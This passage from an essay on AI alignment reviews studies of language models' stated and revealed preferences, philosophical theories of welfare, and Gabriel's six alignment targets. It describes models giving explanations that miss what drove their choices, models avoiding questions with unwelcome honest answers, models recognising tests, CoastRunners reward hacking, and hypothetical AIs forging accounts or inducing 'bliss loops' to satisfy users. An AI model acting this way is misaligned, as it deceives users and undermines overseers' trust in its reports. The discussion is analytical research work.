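Even the best models sometimes pick the same letter whichever outcome is listed first. When GPT-4o had no firm preference it leaned towards "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". This could mean that the model is responding to the letters and has no values to measure. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking one letter is how a model expresses indifference when the prompt doesn't offer that option. Averaging over both orders turns these cases into 50–50 splits, and the fitted utilities then predict the remaining answers much better. That is decent evidence for their reading, though a model that couldn't compare the options at all might produce the same pattern.

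They also asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities from these versions of the questions correlated strongly, so the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of one phrasing.

The paper's most widely quoted result needs more than a stable ranking. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it outright. To get this rate, they fitted a curve for each country:

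U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. If two countries share the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the gap in b divided by a. A rate of ten to one corresponds to a gap of about 2.3a. If the gap were half as large, the rate would fall to about 3.2 to one. So a modest shift in the fitted utilities can change the headline a great deal. A correlation across many outcomes would hardly register it, because it depends mostly on large differences, such as that between a free kayak and an asteroid strike.

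The prompt is also ambiguous because it has the model choose which state of the world it would prefer without specifying that saving one group means the other dies. A model could therefore treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the better one. When a critic reran the comparisons with both groups' fates stated in each option, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. Mazeika replied that the longer options describe different states of the world, so there is no reason to expect identical utilities. But Mazeika also accepted that the models have no single utility function, because the exchange rates are much closer to one to one when the models reason before answering.

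That concession matters because a checker wants one utility function that applies across situations. If the numbers depend on how she phrases the options, or on whether the model thinks before answering, she can't use utilities from a questionnaire to predict what the AI will do at work.

### Stated principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' stated principles with their decisions in concrete scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, each with several scenarios that varied one detail at a time. GPT-4.1, for instance, agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It chose to swerve a self-driving car into one person to spare five pedestrians, but chose not to swerve when doing so would hit two people.

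They measured the gap as the difference between how often the model endorsed a principle in the abstract and how often its decisions followed that principle in the scenarios, both expressed as probabilities. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 scored 1. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, so it had stated too few principles to compare.

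Some of these gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. A person could consistently accept one death to save five but refuse two, if she thinks the benefit must greatly exceed the harm. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, and a model can answer it accurately without sharing the preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that even the scenarios reveal little, because a model reading about an imaginary car is still answering a hypothetical question.

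Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, suspected that forced choice was distorting such comparisons. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, that an earlier research team had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To get each model's stated ranking, they asked it which value in each pair should take priority, using five wordings of the question. To get its revealed ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which it had to choose between two actions, for example while monitoring a clinical trial. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other, and a rating system like the one used for chess players turned the results into a ranking.

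They then compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The three versions of the experiment differed only in whether the model could also answer "equal" or "it depends".

| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither part | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
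| In the stated part only | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| In both parts | Near zero or negative for many models |

The jump from 0.2 to 0.7 happened without any change to the model. When a model has to choose between two values it ranks about equally, its answer is close to random, which distorts the stated ranking. Letting it decline those questions leaves only the comparisons on which it has a firm answer. The figures for Llama-3.1-405B are a striking case from a single model. When neutral answers were allowed in the stated part, more capable models also had higher correlations, but this pattern was absent when both parts forced a choice.

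The bottom row does not show that models act against their values, because Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers before ranking, and many models gave few others. They excluded a model only if more than 99% of its answers were neutral. A model that answered "equal" or "it depends" to 98% of the dilemmas would therefore be included, with only 60 decisions from which to rank 16 values. A ranking based on so few decisions can correlate with almost anything by chance.

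They also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions and telling it to follow that order strictly. A few small models improved modestly, but many got worse, including all the Claude models. The researchers cite earlier work in which the same approach raised agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

A ranking of values may be the wrong thing to test. Suppose an AI's stated function gives truthfulness a weight of 3 and care a weight of 2, and a small lie would save a sick child. If the lie reduces truthfulness by 0.1 units and increases care by 1 unit, it lowers utility by 0.3 and raises it by 2, so the AI should lie. The experiment would nevertheless record that the AI put care above truthfulness, contrary to its ranking. An AI that followed its stated utilities perfectly could therefore score well below 1. The instruction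 to follow the ranking strictly would even forbid the optimal action, because it requires the AI to favour the higher-ranked value however little of it is at stake.

### Whether the stated reason drove the choice

When an AI explains one of its decisions, it can leave out a factor that changed the decision. In Gu and colleagues' dating scenarios, GPT-4.1 had to choose a partner for Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000. It chose the very attractive candidate over the one with the higher income. When the researchers changed Peter to Kate and swapped the candidates' genders, but kept the looks and incomes the same, it chose the higher earner. Asked why, it cited compatibility and financial stability but not gender.

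Freedman and Toni (2026) studied the problem systematically in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They gave models pairs of options described by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For example, two drugs might differ in efficacy, adherence (how reliably patients take the drug), safety and durability, and the model had to pick the one with the better five-year outcome for patients. Other versions concerned public policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model picked an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

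Freedman and Toni used choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute. Their formula is a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is A's lead over B on one attribute (from −2 to 2), each β is the weight of that attribute, and β₀ measures any tendency to favour whichever option is labelled A.

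Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety, 0.3 for adherence and 0.2 for durability, and β₀ is 0. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and adherence, two levels worse on safety and one level worse on durability. The weighted sum is 1.5 + 0.3 − 2 − 0.2 = −0.4, so the formula gives a 40% chance that the model will choose A and predicts that it will choose B. Safety contributes most to that prediction, so it counts as the inferred driver. If the model chose B as predicted but named durability as its reason, its stated reason would differ from the inferred driver.

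On 100 new problems for each theme, the fitted formulas predicted the models' choices 80.4% of the time. The attribute a model named matched the inferred driver 61.0% of the time. When Freedman and Toni had each model score the importance of every attribute in a fresh conversation, the match rate was about the same, at 61.3%.

The gap between 80.4% and 61.0% exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a random guess is right half the time between two options and less often among several attributes. Some mismatches also involve near-ties. The stated reason disagreed with the inferred driver 42.0% of the time when the two strongest attributes had almost the same influence, but only 11.0% of the time when one clearly dominated. The models also didn't name attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models almost never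 cited border thickness.

The researchers also ran a test that didn't rely on the formula being right. They took 314 cases in which the stated reason and the inferred driver differed, and deleted one attribute from the problem to see whether the choice changed. Deleting the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. So in these cases the formula, fitted by outsiders, was a better guide to the decision than the model's own explanation. The stated reason still carried some information, since removing it changed more than a third of the choices.

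Freedman and Toni tested four fairly small models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Reasoning increased agreement between the stated attribute and the inferred driver in all three themes for the two GPT-5 models and Qwen. Agreement fell for Ministral, but its reasoning version is a separately trained model, so reasoning may not be the cause. The problems were artificial and had four visible attributes, whereas real decisions involve far more factors that an explanation could omit.

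### Choices that the model has to carry out

None of these experiments required a model to carry out its choice, so Wang and colleagues had models perform the task they picked. They tested 20 models from ten providers, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 20 or 40 words alphabetically, and then did it. In two others, they chose which of two questions to answer, or which of two professional tasks to begin.

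The models tended to choose the short version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones, even when both required the same amount of text. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the chess-style scale, so a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the awkward question without flattering anyone. Developers list truthfulness among the values they want, but an evaluation that only checks answers for honesty would miss this behaviour, because a model can avoid hard questions without lying.

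The experiment supports part of Mazeika and colleagues' claim about scale. When models chose between questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this correlation came from weaker models that favoured options in a particular position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for professional tasks, and the latter could easily be chance. More capable models seem to choose more consistently, but the evidence is better for questions than for professional tasks.

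These choices are more informative than answers about imaginary cars because the model has to do the work. It is less clear that a model gives up anything by doing it, as a person would give up an afternoon. Wang and colleagues argue that the task itself is what is at stake. They also cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. If a model's preferences influenced its behaviour as much as a person's do, one would expect offers of preferred outcomes to make some difference.

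### Unsettled preferences or unreliable tests

The gap between what models say and what they choose may exist because models lack settled preferences and form a new answer to each prompt. Or models may have preferences that the tests measure inaccurately.

Mahajan and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that low scores are partly due to the tests. If adding two answer options raises a model's score from 0.2 to 0.7, the score of 0.2 can't have depended on the model alone. But they also found that when models were allowed to give neutral answers, they did so for between 48% and 100% of the stated comparisons. "It depends" is often a sensible answer to whether privacy generally matters more than protection. It is harder to defend when a dilemma supplies the details, and several models gave that answer to nearly all the dilemmas.

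Freedman and Toni's results are hard to attribute to the format, because the model gave its choice and its reason in the same short reply. If the model's reasons had been accurate and the tests had only distorted them, deleting the stated attribute should have changed the choice at least as often as deleting the inferred one.

The most likely explanation is that a model has strong dispositions on some comparisons and weak ones on others. When it is forced to choose, its answers are predictable where the disposition is strong and change with the wording where it is weak. This would explain why the fitted utilities are highly accurate, why the exchange rates are unstable and why letting models abstain helps. It wouldn't explain the inaccurate reasons, which seem to be a separate problem.

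A checker can allow for both problems by treating the stated function as a hypothesis and testing it as Freedman and Toni tested reasons. If the AI claims to maximise the user's satisfaction after a year, the checker can alter the facts so that the one-year scores change while tomorrow's stay the same, for instance by adding evidence that a failure would not bother the user much. If the plan is equally likely to be flawed or sound, the pilot's expected score is 8.5. Raising the score for praising a flawed plan from 2 to 8.5 brings the expected score for praise to 8.75, so an AI that follows its stated goal should switch to praise. The checker can then change only how the user would feel tomorrow, which should not affect what the AI proposes.

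Such tests cover only the situations she tries, and Brown and colleagues' proof that no finite number of actions can establish exact alignment still applies. An AI may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and Wang and colleagues note that recent models often do.

Developers have released more capable models since these experiments. Mazeika and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier, Gu and colleagues used ones from early 2025, and the strongest that Wang and colleagues tested came out in early 2026. If coherence keeps rising with capability, a utility function fitted to a newer model may predict its choices better, but that function may still differ from the one the model states. A model that always maximised the user's satisfaction tomorrow would pass every test of coherence, even if it told her that it cared about her satisfaction next year.

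## What it means for a person to be satisfied

When the AI in the business-plan example forges the accounts, the user goes to bed happy. But she wanted a thriving business, and hers is failing. The AI has satisfied her if satisfaction is a feeling, but not if it means getting what she wants. If she knew about the forgery, she might instead want to close the business while she still has some savings. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes a life go well for the person living it. Some think that health, knowledge and friendship are good for a person whether she wants them or not. An AI would have something different to maximise under each view.

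### Pleasure and contentment

Hedonism about welfare is the view that, in the end, only pleasure and pain make a person's life go better or worse for her. Money, friends and health matter only through how they make her feel. An AI that maximised pleasure would look for the most reliable way to produce it, which might not involve money or friends.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI achieving its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. An AI with the goal of making someone smile might manipulate her facial nerves until her face froze in a smile, as Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* recounts. If the developer forbade it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them, according to an account of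 the book by IEET, a technology think tank. If the developer instead asked the AI to make people happy, it could implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains and leave them in a permanent "bliss loop".

Hedonists can agree that the frozen smile is a mistake, since nobody thinks smiles are what matters. The electrodes are harder for them to reject. They can argue that a bliss loop would be monotonous, or would break down sooner than a life among friends. But if the electrodes did produce more pleasure than any alternative, a hedonist would have to recommend them. Anyone who still objects has to reject pleasure as the goal, because wording that goal more carefully wouldn't rule out the electrodes.

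Contentment with one's life is a broader target than pleasure. A mother with a newborn may have a miserable week and still be satisfied with how her life is going. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, notes that the idea that welfare is life satisfaction is popular among social scientists but barely discussed by philosophers. The paper argues that this idea is a version of the view that welfare is getting what you want, applied to your life as a whole. People judge their lives against a standard, so an AI that maximised contentment could hide bad news from them or persuade them to expect less, and either might be easier than improving their lives.

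### The experience machine

The best-known argument against treating feelings as all that matters is Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines a machine that could stimulate your brain so that you felt you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. You could choose your experiences in advance from a large library, and once inside you wouldn't know you were there. Other people could use the machines too, so nobody would need you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects you to refuse.

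We can set out the argument as follows:

1. If only felt experience affects how well a life goes for a person, then a life that feels better is better for her, whatever the facts are.
2. The machine can provide a life that feels better than an ordinary real life.
3. For most people, a lifetime in the machine would nevertheless be worse than an ordinary real life.
4. So something besides felt experience affects how well a life goes.

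The dispute is mostly about whether life in the machine would be worse. Nozick gives three reasons to think it would. People want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. The machine also cuts them off from any reality deeper than what people can construct.

Nozick then imagines machines that supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into the sort of person you would like to be. A result machine would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. Nozick also finds these disturbing, because they live our lives for us, and he suggests that we want to live our own lives in contact with reality. An AI that brought about everything its user hoped to achieve would be much like the result machine, and it wouldn't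 have deceived anyone.

In 1989, Nozick gave a version without the machine. He describes a man who takes pride in art that critics only pretend to admire, and who never finds out about this, his partner's infidelity or his children's hatred of him. Few parents would want such a life for their child, however pleasant it felt. The forged accounts are a smaller example of satisfaction that depends on deception.

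Even if most people would refuse the machine, it doesn't follow that refusing is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people also value wealth, but that doesn't make it a mistake not to value it. The entry therefore recommends reading the argument as an inference to the best explanation: people care about reality for its own sake, most plausibly because it is worth caring about. Nozick himself holds that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. The inference fails if something else explains the refusals better.

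### Testing the refusals

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 students (84%) chose reality over Nozick's machine. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the set-up, such as the fear that it would break down. Without their answers, about 77% of the remaining students still chose reality.

A more serious worry is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Someone with this bias might refuse the machine only because she thinks she is outside it. To test this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his scenario, as described by The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man comes to your door, tells you that your brain has been in an experience machine all your life, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

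| What students learned about their real life | Share who chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| It was in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| It was as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

When students were asked to imagine that they were already inside Nozick's machine, half chose to stay, even though leaving meant a life of luxury in Monaco. If people refuse to enter the machine because reality matters so much to them, most of the students should have wanted to leave. De Brigard concluded that they valued the life they already had, even if it was virtual, and he defended the same explanation again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025).

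The 13% comes from students who were also choosing between an ordinary life and prison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reversing the question, though writers sometimes quote it as if it did. The fairest comparison is the version that gave no details, in which 46% stayed in the machine and a slight majority chose reality. If status quo bias explained everything, about 84% should have stayed in the machine, since about 84% stayed in reality when Nozick's question made that the status quo. The comparison is rough because the students came from different universities, and only Nozick's version promises better experiences in the machine.

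The samples were also small, with 24 students in each of De Brigard's groups according to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), so a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%. The students would also have lost everyone they knew by leaving the machine, and missing one's friends isn't an irrational bias.

Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. He asked his students to advise a stranger called Boris on what would be best for him, ignoring the effects on other people. Boris has just discovered that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must pick the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. 54.5% of the students chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's version. Three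 changes produced most of the rise. Removing distracting details from the scenario added about 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added about 12, and splitting Boris's past evenly between the machine and reality added another 12. Weijers concluded that the fairer scenario provides no strong evidence for or against the view that only felt experience matters.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris's two futures differ in pleasure as well as reality. Someone who values both may think that a great deal of pleasure outweighs reality, and would then recommend the machine without being a hedonist. Rowland gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally happy, and 73 chose reality. Participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious flaw. Rowland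 replies that participants explained their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Indifferent people would also have split roughly evenly between the two answers.

Hedonists still have a good reply to this result. Suppose someone is 95% sure that only pleasure matters, and thinks there is a 5% chance that reality adds 10 units of value to a life. If both lives are equally happy, choosing reality has an expected gain of 0.5 units and sacrifices no pleasure, so she should choose it despite being almost a hedonist. Rowland's experiment can't distinguish her from someone who is certain that reality matters.

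Relationships seem to explain part of the refusal too. In Weijers's later survey of American adults, 42% thought it would be best for them to enter a machine alone. When he added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, the figure rose to 68%. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the share who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%, though a pill that improves your mood doesn't cut you off from the world as the machine does.

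In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from 2020, 77% of the 1,642 professional philosophers who answered said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13% said they would. Philosophers may have thought about the question more than other people have, but many of them also learned from textbooks that "no" is the right answer.

The experiments make it hard to claim that nearly everyone values reality above any amount of pleasure, but they are consistent with the more modest claim that many people give reality some weight. Even that claim raises a problem for an AI that maximises felt satisfaction, because its utility function gives reality no weight. The AI would forge the accounts to raise the user's score by 0.01 if it knew she would never find out.

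### What hedonists can say in reply

In ordinary life, deceptions tend to come out and delusions tend to end badly, so an aversion to both is useful even to someone who cares only about pleasure. That aversion may persist when a philosopher stipulates that nothing can go wrong. People may also bring in moral concerns. Some participants refused the machine because they had responsibilities to others, even though the question was only about what was good for them. The utilitarian philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral concerns also affect comparisons between a real life and an identical simulated one, since only the real life benefits other people.

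Hedonists can also ask how something that never affects a person's experience could be bad for her. Weijers reports that people outside philosophy answer such questions confidently, but that their answers often contradict what they say about related cases, such as an insult the person never learns of. If people's opinions conflict, citing only their reaction to the machine isn't entirely fair to hedonists.

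On a less austere view, only experience matters, but pleasure isn't the only kind that counts. Kraut (2024) argues that virtue would be worthless if it were never active and involved no conscious thoughts or feelings, and that exploring ideas, feeling loved and having a sense of accomplishment are what make a life go well. An AI with this target couldn't just repeat one blissful experience, because it would have to provide a varied inner life. But it could still give a sense of accomplishment to somebody who had accomplished nothing.

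Even if only pleasure matters, it isn't obvious how to add it up over time. Suppose one life scores 2, 4, 6 and 8 for happiness in successive twenty-year periods, and another scores 9, 6, 4 and 2. The totals are 20 and 21, so an AI that adds up happiness would choose the life that gets steadily worse. Nozick thinks most of us would accept a slightly lower total for a life that improves. A hedonist can reply that looking forward to better times is itself pleasant, and that the scores should already include that pleasure.

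### Getting what one wants

An AI that maximises preference satisfaction tries to make the world the way a person wants it to be. The user wants a profitable business, so forged accounts that show a profit would not satisfy her preference. If the business recovers while she is away, her preference is satisfied even though she doesn't know it. On this view, most people should not enter the experience machine, because they want to live in contact with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this also implies the minority who want to plug in would be better off doing so.

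One difficulty is that people want things because of false beliefs. A thirsty man might want to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is water. The usual reply is that he wants to quench his thirst and wants the glass only as a means, so an AI that satisfied his underlying preference would fetch him water. This works for the petrol case, but it requires the AI to work out which preferences are underlying. It also doesn't cover someone who wants a thing for its own sake but would lose interest if she knew more about it.

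A person's choices can be a misleading guide to her preferences even when she has all the facts. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children point to a tray of five treats or a tray of two and receive the other one. Three-year-olds often point to the five, although they understand the rule. An AI that took each choice as a preference would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala adds that wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, so a drug can suppress one without suppressing the other. An AI that satisfied a person's strongest cravings might therefore give her many things she didn't enjoy.

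Other preferences concern things that never affect the person's life. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants her to be cured. Much later, when he has forgotten the meeting, she recovers, and he never hears of it. His preference is satisfied, but it seems odd to say his life has gone better. An AI that maximised his preference satisfaction would count her recovery as a benefit to him. If he also hoped that a distant star had planets, and it did, the AI would have to count that as a benefit too.

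Defenders can restrict the theory to preferences about the person's own life. That excludes the stranger and the star, but the boundary is hard to draw. A mother's hope that her daughter will be happy is about somebody else, but the daughter's ruin would be a disaster in the mother's life. Restricting the theory to preferences whose satisfaction the person experiences would be simpler, but then the undetected betrayals in Nozick's example would no longer make a life worse, and the theory would lose its main advantage over hedonism.

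A preference theorist can also accept the odd result that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit. On this reply, Parfit's hope for the stranger was strong but soon forgotten, so its satisfaction benefits him only slightly, and we mistake that for no benefit at all. Someone who spent thirty years trying to cure the stranger's disease, and died a day before the cure worked, does seem to have had a more successful life than if the cure had failed.

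### Preferences shaped by hardship

People often want less because they have had to settle for less. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants adjust to their options without their noticing. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have.

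Amartya Sen, quoted in Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), observed that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone brought up in comfort. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a labourer in southern India who carried bricks for less pay than the men and had no prospect of promotion. Jayamma seemed to regard this as how things were.

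Suppose an AI has £160 a day to pay two workers who do the same job. The first is used to good wages and is fully satisfied with £100. The second has never earned much and is fully satisfied with £60, and would say so if asked. Paying them £100 and £60 satisfies both, whereas paying each £80 leaves the first dissatisfied. An AI that maximises preference satisfaction will therefore pay the second worker less because she is used to earning less.

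Defenders of preferences point out that adapting is usually sensible. A footballer who injures his knee and comes to prefer coaching has adapted, and few people would say he should spend his life wishing he could still play. Almost all preferences form within limits of some kind, so if we dismissed every preference that did, we would have hardly any left.

Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes these from the unworthy kind by whether the person endorses them on reflection. The footballer can reflect on how he came to love coaching and still love it. The fox would presumably want grapes again if it admitted to itself why it had stopped wanting them.

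Bruckner's test leaves the decision with the person concerned, which is a real advantage over having an expert or an AI declare her preferences defective. But deprivation can also shape the beliefs with which she reflects. If Jayamma had learned from childhood that women deserve lower pay, she might endorse her own acceptance of it after careful thought. A preference theorist can answer that the belief is false, and that we should ask what she would want without it. The target is then no longer what she wants, but what she would want if she knew better. (The theory also has trouble with desires created in order to be satisfied, as in Parfit's case of an addictive drug in unlimited supply.)

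### What a better-informed person would want

The philosopher Peter Railton developed this idea in two papers from 1986, *Facts and Values* and *Moral Realism*. On his account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, would want him to want clear fluids instead.

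Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, because Lonnie-Plus might want different things for himself. Someone who knew every street in the city would have no use for a map, but he would want his ordinary self, who is lost, to have one.

An AI with this target would correct the user's errors before acting on her wishes, as a good adviser might. It would also have to override her whenever its model of her informed self disagreed with her. Objecting might not help, because the AI could attribute any objection to her lack of information. Gabriel adds that full information doesn't guarantee decent or even sensible aims. A well-informed person may still be a sadist who wants to hurt people, or may want to spend his life counting blades of grass.

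David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that the informed self could compare possible lives fairly, because it would need to know what each is like from the inside. Part of what it is like to grow up in an isolated religious community is not knowing the alternatives, and an informed self who has lived a hundred other lives can't return to that ignorance. If she forgets each life before she tries the next, she experiences each authentically but can no longer compare them. If her memories all return at the end, it is unclear why her verdict at that moment should be reliable. Sobel also suggested that she might find our ordinary lives so limited compared with her own that she would want us dead, much as some people would prefer death to severe brain damage.

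Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), questioned the adviser's authority, because absorbing so much information would change a person's character and concerns. The adviser might then be someone the original person wouldn't recognise and has no particular reason to obey.

A preference theorist can adopt a more modest version in which we correct only the errors that bear on the decision. To decide what to do about her company, the business owner needs to know that the accounts are false, but she doesn't need to have lived a hundred lives. She would still be recognisably herself after learning about the accounts. This version handles many everyday cases, but it is less useful when she is deciding what sort of person to become, because the relevant information may itself change her.

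In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed applying idealisation to everyone at once. A superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that follows Fred's volition rather than his decision gives him box B.

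The diamond case is easy because Fred's goal is fixed and he is mistaken only about where the diamond is. Extrapolating a preference to situations nobody foresaw is much harder. Sotala gives the example of American law, which once held that a landowner controlled everything above his land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that choice because otherwise every transcontinental flight would be a series of trespasses. To work this out, one would have to know not only what landowners had preferred but why they wanted to own the air, and whether a plane at high altitude interfered with those purposes. Sotala complains that proposals to extrapolate humanity's moral development still lack a satisfactory definition of the values they start from.

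Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) considers the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. There are many ways to idealise somebody, and they may produce different values. She might become a hermit after a thousand years of solitary study, or a politician after a thousand years of debate. If she picks the procedure that appeals to her now, the result still depends on her unidealised preferences. If she leaves the choice to an idealised self, she has to decide which one. Carlsmith thinks that reflection is still worthwhile, but that at some point a person may have to decide what to value instead of looking for an existing answer.

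It would help an AI to know how often the procedures disagree. If every reasonable way of informing the business owner leads her to reject the forgery, the AI can act on that without deciding which way is best. If the procedures disagree, a stated goal of "what she would want on reflection" doesn't determine an optimal action, and a checker can't complete the calculation until someone specifies which procedure to use.

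### Goods that count whether or not anyone wants them

The remaining option is to set aside the person's attitudes and list what is good for people. Gabriel mentions health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. Sen and Nussbaum favour a related approach, judging how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. On that approach, the underpaid worker is worse off than her colleague even if she doesn't mind, and her contentment gives the AI no reason to pay her less.

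An AI that maximised such a list might interfere in the life of a contented hermit, enrolling him in evening classes and arranging dinner parties for him because he scored badly on education and relationships. Including autonomy on the list gives the AI a reason to leave him alone, but only if autonomy has enough weight, so whoever sets that weight is largely deciding when the AI may override people.

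Railton thought it intolerable for a theory to call something good for a person if that thing could never engage her, even when she was rational and aware. Friendship may be good for almost everyone, but if someone has tried it and found every minute tedious, it is hard to see how an AI benefits her by promoting it. Hedonists have a similar complaint. A life of knowledge, friendship and achievement looks bleak without any enjoyment, which suggests that the enjoyment provided much of its value. One compromise is to count goods on the list only when the person enjoys them. Neither pleasure from an electrode nor a friendship she doesn't enjoy would then improve her life.

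Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the main elements of well-being than about what it is rational to want. That seems right for clean water and freedom from violence, but people disagree much more about how much risk to health an interesting career is worth.

### Six ways to align an AI with one user

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes six things that an AI could align with. The earlier example of the business plan shows how much they differ. Suppose the user is about to apply for a bank loan and tells the AI to write that her plan is brilliant. The plan has an error about costs that she hasn't noticed.

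| The AI aligns with her | What it does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes "Your plan is brilliant" |
| Expressed intentions | Helps her present the plan well, because she wants to impress the bank |
| Revealed preferences | Adds more praise, because she usually ends conversations that contain criticism |
| Informed preferences | Points out the error about costs |
| Interests | Advises her to keep her job, because her health is poor and she needs the insurance |
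| Values | Refuses to help her hide the error from the bank |

King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and was ruined when his wish was granted literally. Gabriel also cites an AI playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better guide than literal instructions, but people can intend foolish or harmful things, and a fast-acting AI may face choices its user hasn't formed any intention about.

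When the user hasn't said what she wants, an AI could infer it from her choices, which economists call her revealed preferences, but Gabriel objects that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. If the user ends critical conversations, she may hate criticism, or she may need only one objection before she goes to fix her plan. Her past choices also reveal little about what she would want in an emergency, because emergencies are rare. And some preferences are about other people's lives, such as whom they sleep with, so an AI that automatically satisfied those preferences could restrict other people's freedom.

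Aligning the AI with the user's interests protects her from herself, but hiding the error from the bank might be in her interest. She might even want to hide it once she knew about it. Gabriel points out that something can be good for a person without her being entitled to it, as with theft. To explain why the AI should refuse to hide the error, we need a principle that gives the bank some standing as well.

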